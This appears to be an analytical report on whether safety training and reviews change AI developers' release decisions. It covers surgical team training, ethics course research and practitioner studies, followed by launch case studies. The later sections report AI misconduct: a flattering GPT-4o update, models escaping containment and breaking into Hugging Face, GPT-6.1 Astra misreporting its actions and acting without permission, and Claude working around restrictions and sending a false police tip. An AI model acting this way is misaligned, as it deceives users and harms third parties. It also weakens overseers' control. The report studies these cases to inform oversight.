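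Small effects are also harder to detect. For an 80% chance of finding an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a simple experiment needs about 15.7/d² people per group. That means about 12 people per group to detect the effect on learning, 42 for behaviour and 230 for safety outcomes. This helps explain why researchers so often use only a test or questionnaire. Hutchinson and colleagues found only three studies that reported accidents and injuries.

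### Ethics courses

Ethics courses are closer to what AI engineers learn than ladder safety training is, but the evidence that they work is weaker. *A meta analytic investigation of business ethics instruction* pooled 25 programmes and found a minimal effect on ethical perceptions, behaviour or awareness. A later review, *What is Working, What is Not, and What We Need to Know* (2017), found focused workshops for professionals especially effective, but also considerable problems with how researchers had measured success.

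Research ethics courses for scientists have a similar record. According to *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online*, most studies show modest effects at best, though recent reviews suggest that the courses are improving. *A Taxonomy for Research Integrity Training* cites the ethicist Michael Kalichman's view that nobody knows whether such training works, partly because courses have different aims and researchers measure them differently.

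Some training may backfire. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* found no support for its intervention, which seemed, if anything, to encourage researchers to rationalise bad practice. The article also mentions evidence that ethics training can make people overconfident about handling problems. An engineer with a certificate in AI safety could likewise become less inclined to ask for a second opinion.

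These courses may do poorly because of how universities run them. *America COMPETES at 5 years* examined the training plans of research-intensive American universities. In 86% of the plans, trainees received ethics training only once. None of the plans required lead researchers to take part, whereas the VHA trained surgeons along with everyone else. A student could therefore learn to question a doubtful result and then return to a laboratory whose head had not taken the course.

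### Practice, whole teams and a new procedure

The VHA programme combined team training with a new procedure and a year of coaching, and the results don't show how much each part contributed. Neily and colleagues suspect that the briefing was a key component because it gave the team a final chance to correct problems. If they are right, a hospital that copied only the one-day course might have saved few patients.

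Broader research on accident prevention also favours changing working conditions as well as workers' behaviour. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a review of 100 studies, found strong evidence that measures aimed at groups or whole organisations have greater effects than those aimed at individuals. Engineering changes were the most effective, particularly when they did not depend on workers deciding to use them. For example, a guard that covers a saw blade protects even workers who learned nothing from their training.

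For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a default that denies access to files and the internet until someone grants it. This would probably work better than a lecture about excessive permissions. Engineers would still need some training to judge when to override the default.

### Authority to stop

Many oil and construction companies give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks dangerous without first asking a manager. The VHA taught a milder practice, in which any team member could challenge a colleague. The briefing gave them time to do so before the operation began, when a delay was least harmful. Little research appears to isolate the effect of stop-work authority, so the case for it rests mainly on reasoning.

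That reasoning is fairly strong for AI releases. In the invented example used earlier, engineers noticed 60% of serious faults and raised half of those, and 6.3% of faults changed a release. Suppose engineers could pause a release until someone fixed the fault, and were willing to do so for 20% of the faults they noticed. Then

0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12,

so 12% of faults would change a release, nearly twice as many, even though engineers would be much more reluctant to pause a release than to raise a concern.

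The effect of a pause depends largely on who can lift it. If an executive can do so at once, the authority to pause only guarantees that the concern reaches an executive. Assuming engineers paused releases as readily as they now raise concerns, the share would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.3, or 9%. If nobody can overrule an engineer, one mistaken engineer can hold up a product indefinitely. A reasonable compromise would be to let an executive lift a pause only after recording the reasons. The company should also count false alarms and how often engineers use the authority, since it would change nothing if they were all afraid to use it.

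### From operating rooms to AI releases

Surgery differs from AI development in ways that probably helped the VHA. Surgical teams repeat known procedures, so a checklist can cover most of what commonly goes wrong, whereas a new model may have a fault that nobody has thought to list. Surgical teams also learn within days or weeks whether a patient has recovered, but harm from a model may appear months after release, when the engineers have moved on to another product. Few surgeons would argue for operating without the right implant, while colleagues at an AI company can disagree in good faith about whether a risk justifies a delay.

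Releases are also too rare for a similar evaluation. Suppose a developer makes 20 major releases a year and 17 in 1,000 cause serious harm, which is about one failure every three years. If training lowered the rate to 14 in 1,000, as in the VHA's trained hospitals, there would be one about every three and a half years, and no evaluator could detect that change within a reasonable time.

The comparison works better for tests than for releases. Developers test models far more often than they release them, and a model that connects to a forbidden computer may do so within hours. Before each high-risk test, the team could hold a short briefing on what the model can reach, who is watching it and who may shut it down. Such a briefing might have helped prevent the Hugging Face break-in. Engineers, security staff and the manager responsible for the test could practise the briefing together on a simulated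 escape. The developer could then count unsafe permissions and unauthorised connections, which are common enough to measure and occur before the release decision.

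## Surveys and interviews with people who build AI

AI development has no equivalent of the surgical study, but researchers have interviewed many people who build AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. The studies cover "responsible AI", the industry's usual name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and similar concerns. Most deal with older predictive systems, and few with the large generative models that frontier safety policies cover.

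### What 161 studies found

| Method | Papers | Average number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 106 | 27 |
| Surveys | 28 | 201 |
| Workshops | 26 | 12 |
| Observation of people at work | 3 | – |
| Controlled experiments | 2 | – |

Some papers used more than one method. The papers include only two controlled experiments, so they provide very little evidence on what makes engineers or companies change. They provide much better evidence on what practitioners know and what practitioners think gets in their way.

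Practitioners have become more aware of AI ethics. Studies up to 2022 often found developers who did not see fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. In newer studies, even staff without a responsible AI role can explain why responsible AI matters. Part of this difference could arise because the studies interviewed different people, but Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they also described a shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The change is hard to attribute to training, because practitioners in the United States and Britain often traced their awareness to company policies and public debate, and those in Europe often traced it to privacy law.

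Awareness has grown faster than knowledge. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lack the expertise or training for it. Some engineers tried to remove bias by deleting a person's sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. Others ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without understanding them and used the results to justify their model, so they could truthfully tick a box saying that the team had tested for bias.

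### Why the work loses out

More than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Responsible AI teams are short of staff and often have to fit their tests into a product team's schedule and budget, which leaves time only for a superficial evaluation. Leaders push back when the work would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners avoid responsible AI work altogether and choose projects with better resources. Startups tend to have even less time for it because they are trying to survive.

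Conditions for responsible AI work have improved somewhat. In *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), 11 of 26 interviewees did this work as volunteers outside their official jobs. Studies since 2023 more often describe dedicated roles and established procedures, and some practitioners' performance targets now include documentation. Deng and colleagues warn that this can turn into "symbolic compliance", in which a company adds committees and paperwork but builds the same products. Legal scholars have described the same development in personnel departments after the United States passed anti-discrimination laws.

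The figure of 120 counts papers, so it does not mean that three quarters of companies have the problem. Many interviewees also work on responsible AI themselves, and few people in any department think it has enough staff. But the same complaints recur over six years, in several countries and in many kinds of job, so they are hard to dismiss.

It is less clear how well the older studies describe the companies with the most capable models. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Launch pressure is probably at least as strong there, but most of these companies have formal rules for releases, which many teams in those studies lacked.

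### What engineers do with a concern

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked software engineers inside and outside AI about ethical concerns they had had at work and what they did about them. They surveyed 115 people and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

What happened next depended a good deal on how much of the company's business the concern called into question.

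| Subject of the concern | Example | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A bug | A safety fault in a simulation of construction cranes | The company investigated and found a data entry error |
| A feature | Rounded map coordinates that could deny people flood insurance | The client rejected a fix, a manager threatened to fire the engineer, and the engineer quit |
| A product | A model to find customers likely to take on unsustainable debt | The engineer resigned and doubts that the model was ever used |
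| The business itself | Payday lending | The engineer saw no point in raising it |

The first two examples come from the same engineer, who noticed and raised both faults and proposed a reasonable repair for the second. A lack of training therefore can't explain why one attempt worked and the other failed. There had recently been several serious crane accidents, and everyone involved wanted the simulation to be right, whereas the insurance client did not care. At an AI developer, a safety course may likewise help engineers get a broken filter repaired but do little for those who think the company should not release the product at all.

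Engineers also described what kept them from acting. Some had families to support, or a work visa that would force them to leave the country if they lost their job and did not quickly find another. Hostile managers discouraged them, and they did not want to disappoint friendly ones. One interviewee found it easier to object when working remotely, because the manager's opinion mattered less. A safety course can do little about most of these obstacles.

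Self-reports are good evidence of such obstacles, because often only the engineer knows why he or she kept quiet. They can also show how much influence people believe they have, but not what would have happened if those people had not intervened. For example, a machine learning researcher worried that a system for identifying faces would be used for surveillance, and persuaded managers to build one that only checks whether two photos show the same person. The researcher argued that the team was too small for the harder task. Even if the researcher answers honestly, an interview cannot establish whether the objection changed the product or the managers would later have noticed the staff shortage and made the same choice.

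Widder and colleagues recruited people who had concerns and wanted to talk about them, so their results do not show how common such concerns are. A survey by researchers in Oslo gives some idea, finding that more than half of 421 developers had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, according to IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). Many of those who felt regret may never have mentioned it to a manager.

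### How engineers learn, and how teachers judge their courses

Madaio, Kapania and colleagues (2024), in *Learning about Responsible AI On-The-Job*, interviewed 16 AI practitioners and 24 people who had created courses or other learning materials for practitioners. Some employers required a course, but many practitioners had taught themselves from research papers, internal videos and social media. They worried whether these sources were reliable.

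The course creators had trouble finding out whether participants had learned anything. They could easily test technical skills, such as calculating a fairness metric. For harder skills, such as foreseeing how a product might hurt people, they relied on anecdotes and testimonials from participants, which are mostly evidence of reaction in Kirkpatrick's terms. One creator observed that employees would say they knew of their company's AI principles but could not name any.

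Companies also wanted short courses that could reach everybody. Several course creators preferred live teaching in small groups, where people can argue about a case, but felt pressure to produce material for self-study. One designed an exercise that anyone could finish in 45 minutes to an hour, and another considered a five-minute video. These formats resemble the short online courses that had weak effects in the experiments. Companies seem to have chosen them more to save time and money than because they believed they work.

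The courses were weakest at preparing people to speak up. Teachers struggled to show participants how to take a concern to a manager, and participants did not know how to justify a concern to their leaders. Training engineers and managers together, as the VHA did with surgeons and nurses, would let engineers practise raising objections with the managers who would receive them.

Teachers and learners disagreed about what a course should contain. Learners wanted exact instructions for passing the company's review. Teachers feared such instructions would encourage box-ticking, and wanted people to learn to think for themselves. Both have a point, because an engineer who has to set an agent's permissions tomorrow needs a procedure, but no procedure covers a fault nobody has seen before.

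Colleagues also teach one another. *The Conduit by which Change Happens* (Solyst, Wilcox and Madaio, 2025) explored this in workshops with 21 responsible AI educators from industry. Such teaching benefits a company but makes the effect of training harder to measure. If trained engineers pass on half of what they gained to untrained colleagues, a comparison of the two groups will find only half of the course's effect. Assigning whole teams to training, instead of individuals, would reduce the problem.

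A few researchers have compared groups. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) describes practitioners who saw memorable stories of harm from AI and a baseline group who did not. Those who saw the stories seemed to learn much more, and some named actions they intended to take. In the baseline group, people who regarded reviews as a formality mostly kept listing superficial harms. The sample was too small for statistical claims, and people may not act on their intentions. But stories are easy to add to a course, and this result fits the hint from the experiment with the ACM code of ethics that knowing about a real scandal matters more than reading rules.

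### Google's moral imagination workshops

*Engaging Engineering Teams Through Moral Imagination* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2023) argues that courses for individuals have a basic weakness. Teams make most design decisions, so an engineer who takes a course still has to convince the others. Several members may also share a worry while each believes that nobody else does. Google's workshops therefore take a whole team for one or two days.

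Facilitators first write a story about the future of the team's technology. Team members play the people it affects, such as users, regulators or attackers. They then discuss which values are at stake and who is responsible, and write down commitments, such as investigating a risk or changing a design. Ideally, these commitments go into the documents the team already uses to plan its work.

By 2025, Google had held more than 70 workshops with about 1,000 participants. In *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration*, Lange, Keeling and colleagues (2026) assessed the workshops using facilitators' notes, workshop materials, interviews, and observation of ten sessions, and identified 24 typical failures. In one session, a senior manager presented the team's past decisions as ethically justified, and the junior members fell silent. The facilitators then asked everyone to write down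 their answers before speaking. By the afternoon, junior engineers were challenging the manager's points. A company could also have people write down their answers before speaking in a release meeting.

But nobody has measured whether the workshops changed what the teams built. The 2023 article left the question of whether they were effective to other work. Three years later, Lange and colleagues still had no formal evaluation of outcomes and no systematic data on whether teams kept their commitments. Google could have collected at least the data on commitments with fairly little effort by contacting every team after six months.

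The most useful finding is that teams kept paying attention to commitments in their planning documents, whereas workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little lasting effect. Writing commitments down may well help, since people then see them every week. The teams that did so may also have been more committed already, in which case writing them down explains less of the difference.

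Participation was voluntary, and teams tended to postpone when a major launch, and therefore a release decision, was near. Comparing teams that attended with teams that did not would therefore overstate the workshops' effect.

### Asking practitioners what would help

*An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) examines what stops practitioners from making responsible decisions. The researchers interviewed seven practitioners, surveyed 51 and then discussed the findings with four industry experts. They conclude that companies have not turned ethical guidelines into working procedures, and that engineers need both ethical and technical skills.

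This agrees with the larger review but adds little independent evidence. The researchers found interviewees through their own industry contacts, and only three of the seven had expertise in AI. They asked people about decisions but did not follow any decision from proposal to release. The four experts could judge whether the findings sounded right, which is a weaker test than comparing them with what companies did.

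*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes a course that draws on a 2026 survey by Evans and Maris. Respondents felt least sure about how to turn ethical requirements into design measures, and they wanted practical exercises, realistic cases and concrete tools. In the three-hour session, groups of up to seven people identify problems in a proposed AI system, link them to standard ethical requirements, choose measures to address them, and consider where two requirements conflict.

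The course seems well suited to the gap that respondents described, and it is closer to an engineer's job than a video about principles. However, the survey measured confidence, which can be a poor guide to skill. The engineers who misused fairness metrics may have felt sure of themselves, and a good course might lower confidence at first by showing people how much they had overlooked. To test the course, an evaluator could give participants an unfamiliar system a month later and have experts judge the measures they choose, without knowing who took the course.

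### Tools that people like

Companies also give engineers checklists, software toolkits and documentation templates. In a 2024 scoping study, Berman, Goyal and Madaio examined 37 publications about evaluations of such tools. Most evaluations looked at whether people could use the tool and found it helpful, and few looked at whether it changed how anyone developed AI.

Usability matters because engineers will ignore a tool they cannot understand, but a tool can be easy to use without changing what they do. Suppose a company gives a new checklist to 20 teams. Eighteen (90%) find it easy to use, which is all a usability study would report. Ten add a safeguard afterwards, but so do nine of 20 similar teams without the checklist. The checklist may therefore account for only one safeguard, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

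An effective tool can also be unpopular. A team will probably give poor ratings to a checklist that forces it to postpone a launch by two weeks, especially if the delay was justified.

### Researchers who work for the companies

Many researchers who study AI practitioners work for AI companies. The 161-study review has nine authors, five of them at Microsoft Research. Everyone who worked on the study of on-the-job learning was employed by a large technology company at the time. The workshop researchers are current or former Google employees, and three of them own shares in its parent company.

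There would be much less evidence without researchers employed by AI companies, because outsiders have trouble getting access. These researchers have also published findings unflattering to their employers, such as the pressure to keep courses short and the lack of data on the workshops. Still, Lange and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out self-serving bias in the facilitators' judgments. Engineers may also be less frank with an interviewer who works for the same company. The findings about obstacles are therefore more believable than any favourable account of a company's own programme.

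### Safety-culture surveys and Boeing

Industries with a longer history of accidents question staff more systematically, using safety-culture surveys about how an organisation treats safety in everyday work. In the US government's survey for hospitals, for example, staff say whether they speak up about dangers to patients and feel free to question people with more authority. They also say whether management takes an interest in safety only after something has gone wrong, and how many incidents they have reported in the past year.

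A safety review of Boeing shows what such questions can uncover. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress required an expert panel to examine the safety culture of manufacturers that check their own aircraft on the government's behalf. The panel studied seven surveys and more than 4,000 pages of company documents, interviewed over 250 people, and reported on Boeing in February 2024.

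The panel found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff on safety culture. Boeing had reporting channels, but employees doubted these would protect them from retaliation. Its safety procedures and training were complex and kept changing, which left people confused about their role. The company had reorganised the unit that checks aircraft for the government, so that managers had fewer chances to interfere. But the panel thought managers could still punish the unit's employees through their pay or their place in the order of layoffs.

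A completion rate would have revealed none of this. An average survey score might have hidden much of it too. Suppose 90% of a company's 200 managers feel able to raise a concern, but only 60% of its 800 engineers do. The average is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66,

or 66%, which conceals a gap of 30 percentage points. An AI developer that surveys its staff, as the EU's Code of Practice suggests, should therefore report managers and engineers separately. It should also ask its safety reviewers who decides their pay.

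A survey could help Boeing's panel find out whether people trusted the channels they were told to use in safety training. The panel did not estimate whether the training had changed any design decision, and a survey alone could not have shown this.

No AI developer appears to have published a staff survey of this kind. Anthropic published a survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers in December 2025, but it was about how Claude had changed their work. Anthropic could ask the same people a few more questions, such as whether they have ever kept quiet about a risk before a launch, and what happened the last time they raised one.

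## What launch records show about reviews and red-team exercises

Engineers can describe in an interview what they think stops a concern from changing a release. For a few releases, a company or a review body has also published what testers or reviewers found and what happened to the plan afterwards. An evaluator can ask of each account what people found, who knew about it, what the company decided and what it would probably have done otherwise, though the answer to that last question is always partly a guess.

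### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, OpenAI began restoring the previous version.

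OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks. OpenAI ran automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and safety tests that could block a launch. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what the company informally calls "vibe checks". Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test to compare their reactions with those of other users.

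The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages it. The company's researchers were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

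OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable figures and the testers' unease. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

The testers spoke up and the people deciding on the launch knew about their doubts, so the second and third of the four steps by which a concern can change a release worked. The main failure was at the fourth step, when the decision-makers chose not to act. The first step was also weak, because the testers noticed that something was wrong but didn't work out what it was.

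The A/B test was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and it judged A/B tests by the same kind of ratings. A model trained on approval will tend to do well on a test that measures it. The testers' impressions were valuable because they did not depend on those ratings.

A course on sycophancy might have helped the testers say that the model was breaking the Model Spec, which is harder to dismiss than a feeling. But OpenAI could well have launched the update anyway, because it would still have had the favourable figures and no rule requiring it to give the testers' view more weight.

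The testers' unease looks more persuasive now than it could have in April 2025, because we now know the outcome. Suppose a company prepares 40 updates, four of which have a serious fault. Its testers feel uneasy about three of the faulty updates and nine of the 36 sound ones. If the company blocked all 12, only three of those decisions (25%) would be justified. If a course taught the testers to describe problems precisely, and they then objected to the same three faulty updates but only three sound ones, half of the blocked updates would have a serious fault. The course would have made their warnings more useful without helping them catch more faults.

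OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the preceding year, and a decision log with the testers' comments on each would show whether such doubts were rare or routine.

The testers probably didn't cause the withdrawal either. OpenAI attributes it to two days of monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. If the testers had said nothing, OpenAI would probably have released the update on the same day and withdrawn it at about the same time.

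Testers' impressions may have had more influence on later launches. OpenAI promised to treat issues such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

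### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI changed its plans at least four times in the summer and autumn of 2026.

| What OpenAI found | What it did |
|---|---|
| Its models had broken into Hugging Face in July | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, and some larger runs for longer |
| In August, it could not rule out that its model Astra had critical cyber capabilities | Slowed the release for more testing, then restricted the strongest cyber capabilities |
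| In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in alignment tests | Shelved the planned October release |

The first decision was to pause work inside the company. OpenAI used the pause to improve the isolation of its training systems and expand its monitoring, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run that it had held back for longer. It is easy to say what would have happened without the pause, because the work was already under way and would presumably have continued. But the pause followed an attack on another company, so it shows that OpenAI responded to an incident. A review that found the same weakness in June might not have led OpenAI to pause.

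In the second case, a test influenced a release before anything had gone wrong. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that internal evaluations had prompted OpenAI to expand safety testing and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations received it first, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its most powerful cyber capabilities.

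Without the evaluations, OpenAI would probably have released the model earlier and with fewer restrictions. The break-in makes it hard to say how much the evaluations affected the release. After July, everyone at OpenAI knew that its models could attack other companies' computers, and the company might have added restrictions even without a new test result.

In the third case, OpenAI's monitoring software detected the research model using the configuration error, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, which summarizes the company's November account. An engineer may have made the error, which would make it the kind of fault safety training aims to prevent. But because software detected the problem, the response does not show how well staff notice faults.

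GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of people inside a company changing a release. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) reported for the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI canceled the release after researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, but it was not always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was not reliable enough to release.

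Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), an Associated Press report, called it a delay. Both descriptions are defensible, because GPT-6.1 Astra did not come out in October, but OpenAI said it would use the same base model for later versions. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, about seven weeks after the announcement. An evaluator who counts changed releases would need to decide in advance how to classify such cases, since a cancellation sounds much more serious than a seven-week wait for the next version.

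### Did OpenAI's new rules stop GPT-6.1 Astra?

In its May 2025 post-mortem on the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI wrote that it had used its tests for deception more to track progress than to block launches, and it promised to change this. Sixteen months later, it held back a model partly because of deception. The GPT-4o failure may therefore have led to a rule that stopped this release.

There is some reason to believe this. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than its predecessor, and users might have liked that in a short A/B test, just as they liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. Under the old rules, good ratings could have outweighed the deception results. According to its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. OpenAI therefore had more formal ways to stop a model than in 2025.

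However, much more than the rules had changed. A flattering chatbot is worrying, but an agent that exceeds its instructions can damage other people's computers, as OpenAI's agents had done that summer. The announcement also came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump at the White House, and about a week after OpenAI had paused training. Under that pressure, OpenAI might have shelved the model even without a rule on deception.

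OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want a coding agent that misreports what it has done or changes files it was not asked to touch, so a company that cared only about sales might also have delayed it.

The August delay is better evidence that a safety rule changed a decision. Many customers would pay for a model that is very good at finding security flaws, while most of the harm from misuse would fall on others. A company that cared only about sales would have had less reason to restrict such a model, apart from the risk of lawsuits or new regulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also set a threshold for critical cyber capabilities before the tests, so the company could not easily have chosen a standard to suit the result.

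The standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed is less clear. Jain compared it with its predecessor, but GPT-6 Astra had serious problems of its own. Jackson (2026) points out in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that, on the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute published results from simulations in which GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorised attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. If a new model only has to match the previous one, any fault in the previous model becomes acceptable in the next.

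The successor does not show whether the standard was strict. In a critical review, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) found GPT-6.2 Astra "pretty misaligned" and complained that it often went beyond its task. That is one writer's judgment, and the model may still have improved on the version OpenAI shelved. Outsiders would need test results for both versions to compare them. When OpenAI makes a big launch, it describes its safety testing in a public system card, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the released model. A company has less reason to publish one for a model it never releases, so outsiders may have less evidence about a shelved release than about an ordinary one.

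In November, OpenAI said that it had postponed GPT-6.1 Astra and other models that did not yet meet its safety standards, and that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases, according to EconoTimes. Models and their safeguards must now pass a safety review before they move from research to use by employees, and again before public release. If the account is accurate, reviews affect release dates at OpenAI. To measure how much, an evaluator would need each model's planned release date, recorded before the review began.

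### Filter thresholds and internet access

Most decisions that make a product safer are much smaller than these. Microsoft, for example, describes lowering the risk of MAI-Image-1, its own image generator, by changing a filter threshold. A team can make this engineering choice without postponing anything.

A filter typically scores each request or image for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks everything above a threshold. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. With a high threshold, the filter blocks 70 of those, along with 50 harmless requests. With a lower one, it blocks 90 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold therefore cuts the number of harmful requests that get through from 30 to 10, but wrongly blocks 250 more harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but a team that adjusts a filter faces the same trade-off.

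The MAI-Image-1 case is useful because it would not show up in a count of delayed or cancelled releases, or in Microsoft's total of nearly 2,500 reviews. It is difficult to say what would have happened if nobody had changed the threshold before launch. Users might have complained about harmful images and the team might have changed it a week later, in which case the benefit would be one week of better filtering. If nobody had complained, the benefit could have lasted as long as the product.

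A changed threshold is one of the easiest effects of a safety review to measure if the company saves the old threshold, the new one, and the reason for the change. It can then run both settings on the same sample of requests and count how many results differ.

A team's test setup is also an engineering choice, and it can cause harm before any launch review. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

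In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police, who had marked the tip as spam, objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report it. Training engineers to respond to incidents would not have helped during those two months, because nobody can raise a concern about an action that nobody has seen. A rule requiring someone to read the records of each test within a day might have helped.

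The findings very probably changed Anthropic's test set-up, because without these incidents it would presumably have kept running some evaluations with live access. Suspending live access also protects against mistakes by engineers who have forgotten their training or never had any. OpenAI chose a similar remedy, and EconoTimes reports that it now trains models without live internet access during research.

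However, a test without internet access may be less realistic. A model might behave well on a simulated website and badly on a real one, or recognise the simulation and act differently. Engineers who want to restore access for a particular test will have to judge whether the extra realism justifies the danger. They may need more safety training to make that decision than they needed before the suspension.

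### A review that held back grant money

Stanford University has tried a review whose influence is easier to study. Under its Ethics and Society Review, researchers who win a grant from a participating programme receive the money only after completing the review. They first write a statement about how their project could harm society and how they will prevent it. A panel of academics from different disciplines then comments on the statement and can ask for changes.

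In *Ethics and society review*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the panel's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme and considered 41 proposals. They asked researchers whether the review had influenced the design of their project, and 15 of 26 respondents said it had (58%, 95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). All 26 were willing to submit future projects to the panel.

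This is one of very few reviews of AI work whose organisers have published a figure for its influence on the work. A change in a project's design counts as behaviour in Kirkpatrick's terms, whereas willingness to return counts only as reaction.

The figure still depends on researchers' own reports. A researcher who added one sentence about privacy and another who abandoned a dangerous dataset could both answer yes. Some may have said yes to please a panel they expected to meet again. Others may have already planned the change, or might have made it later when a colleague raised the same issue. The evaluators also helped create the review, so they had an interest in a good result.

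Comparing each proposal before and after the review would reduce some of these problems. Independent experts could read both versions without knowing which came first and judge which protected better against harm. They could tell whether the design had changed or only the wording, but not what the researchers would have done without the review.

The timing probably helped, because Stanford's panel commented before projects received funding, when researchers could still change a dataset or consult another group of people fairly easily. OpenAI's testers tried the GPT-4o update when it was nearly finished. An AI developer could copy the Stanford approach by withholding computing time from a new project until the team had completed a review. This might change more projects than a review in the last week before launch, although nobody can foresee every fault before a model exists.

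Holding back the money also gave busy researchers a reason to take part, but they may not have taken the questions seriously. If every project eventually receives its grant, researchers may learn to write whatever satisfies the panel. University researchers also face less commercial pressure than a product team. The 58% is therefore a poor forecast of what a similar review would achieve at an AI company.

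### Does any company credit its staff training?

No AI developer appears to have publicly credited a safety course with changing a release. The companies attribute such changes to tests, monitoring, user feedback and new rules.

OpenAI comes closest in its account of GPT-4o, which describes the expert testers as experienced model designers who have "internalized the Model Spec". They evidently knew the company's standards well, but OpenAI does not explain how they learned them. They may have taken a course, helped to write the Model Spec, or worked with it for a long time. Some of them noticed a problem that the automated tests had missed. This was the one case where their preparation might have changed a release, but OpenAI overruled them.

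After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI listed six improvements to its process, and none of them was staff training. The closest was a promise to give hands-on testing more weight. A course could teach executives to do that, but a rule that lets testers' doubts block a launch is more direct, and new executives have to follow it too.

If a post-mortem doesn't mention training, that is only weak evidence that training does nothing. Post-mortems explain what went wrong, so their writers have little reason to mention a course that helped engineers avoid other faults. If a course leads an engineer to give an agent narrower permissions and this prevents an incident, no one writes a report. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra may also have learned in training what to look for or whom to tell.

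Companies could learn more by asking, in each incident report, how the person who noticed the fault recognised it, for instance from a checklist, a course, an earlier incident or experience. People often misremember where they learned something, so the answers would not establish the effect of training, but they would at least show whether engineers ever mention their training.

### The bias of published accounts

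A company chooses which of its decisions to describe, and it has good reasons to prefer the flattering ones. Suppose reviewers object to 30 releases in a year. The company changes six, overrules the reviewers on the other 24, and publishes three of the changes as case studies. A reader would see three objections that all led to changes, although the company acted on only 20% of the objections it received. When a company overrules its reviewers, the public more often learns about it from former employees, who have their own biases.

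The GPT-4o account is more believable than most because it embarrasses the company. OpenAI could not hide that the update had failed, but it could have left out its own testers' doubts. The software developer Simon Willison had called OpenAI's first statement "relatively thin". In a post on 2 May, Willison (2025) welcomed this longer account and compared it to a good engineering report on a service failure. The comparison is apt, but a company that reports one failure honestly may still not disclose others.

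Decisions that make a company look responsible warrant more suspicion. Jackson expected critics to say OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only to attract attention from investors and the public, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive.

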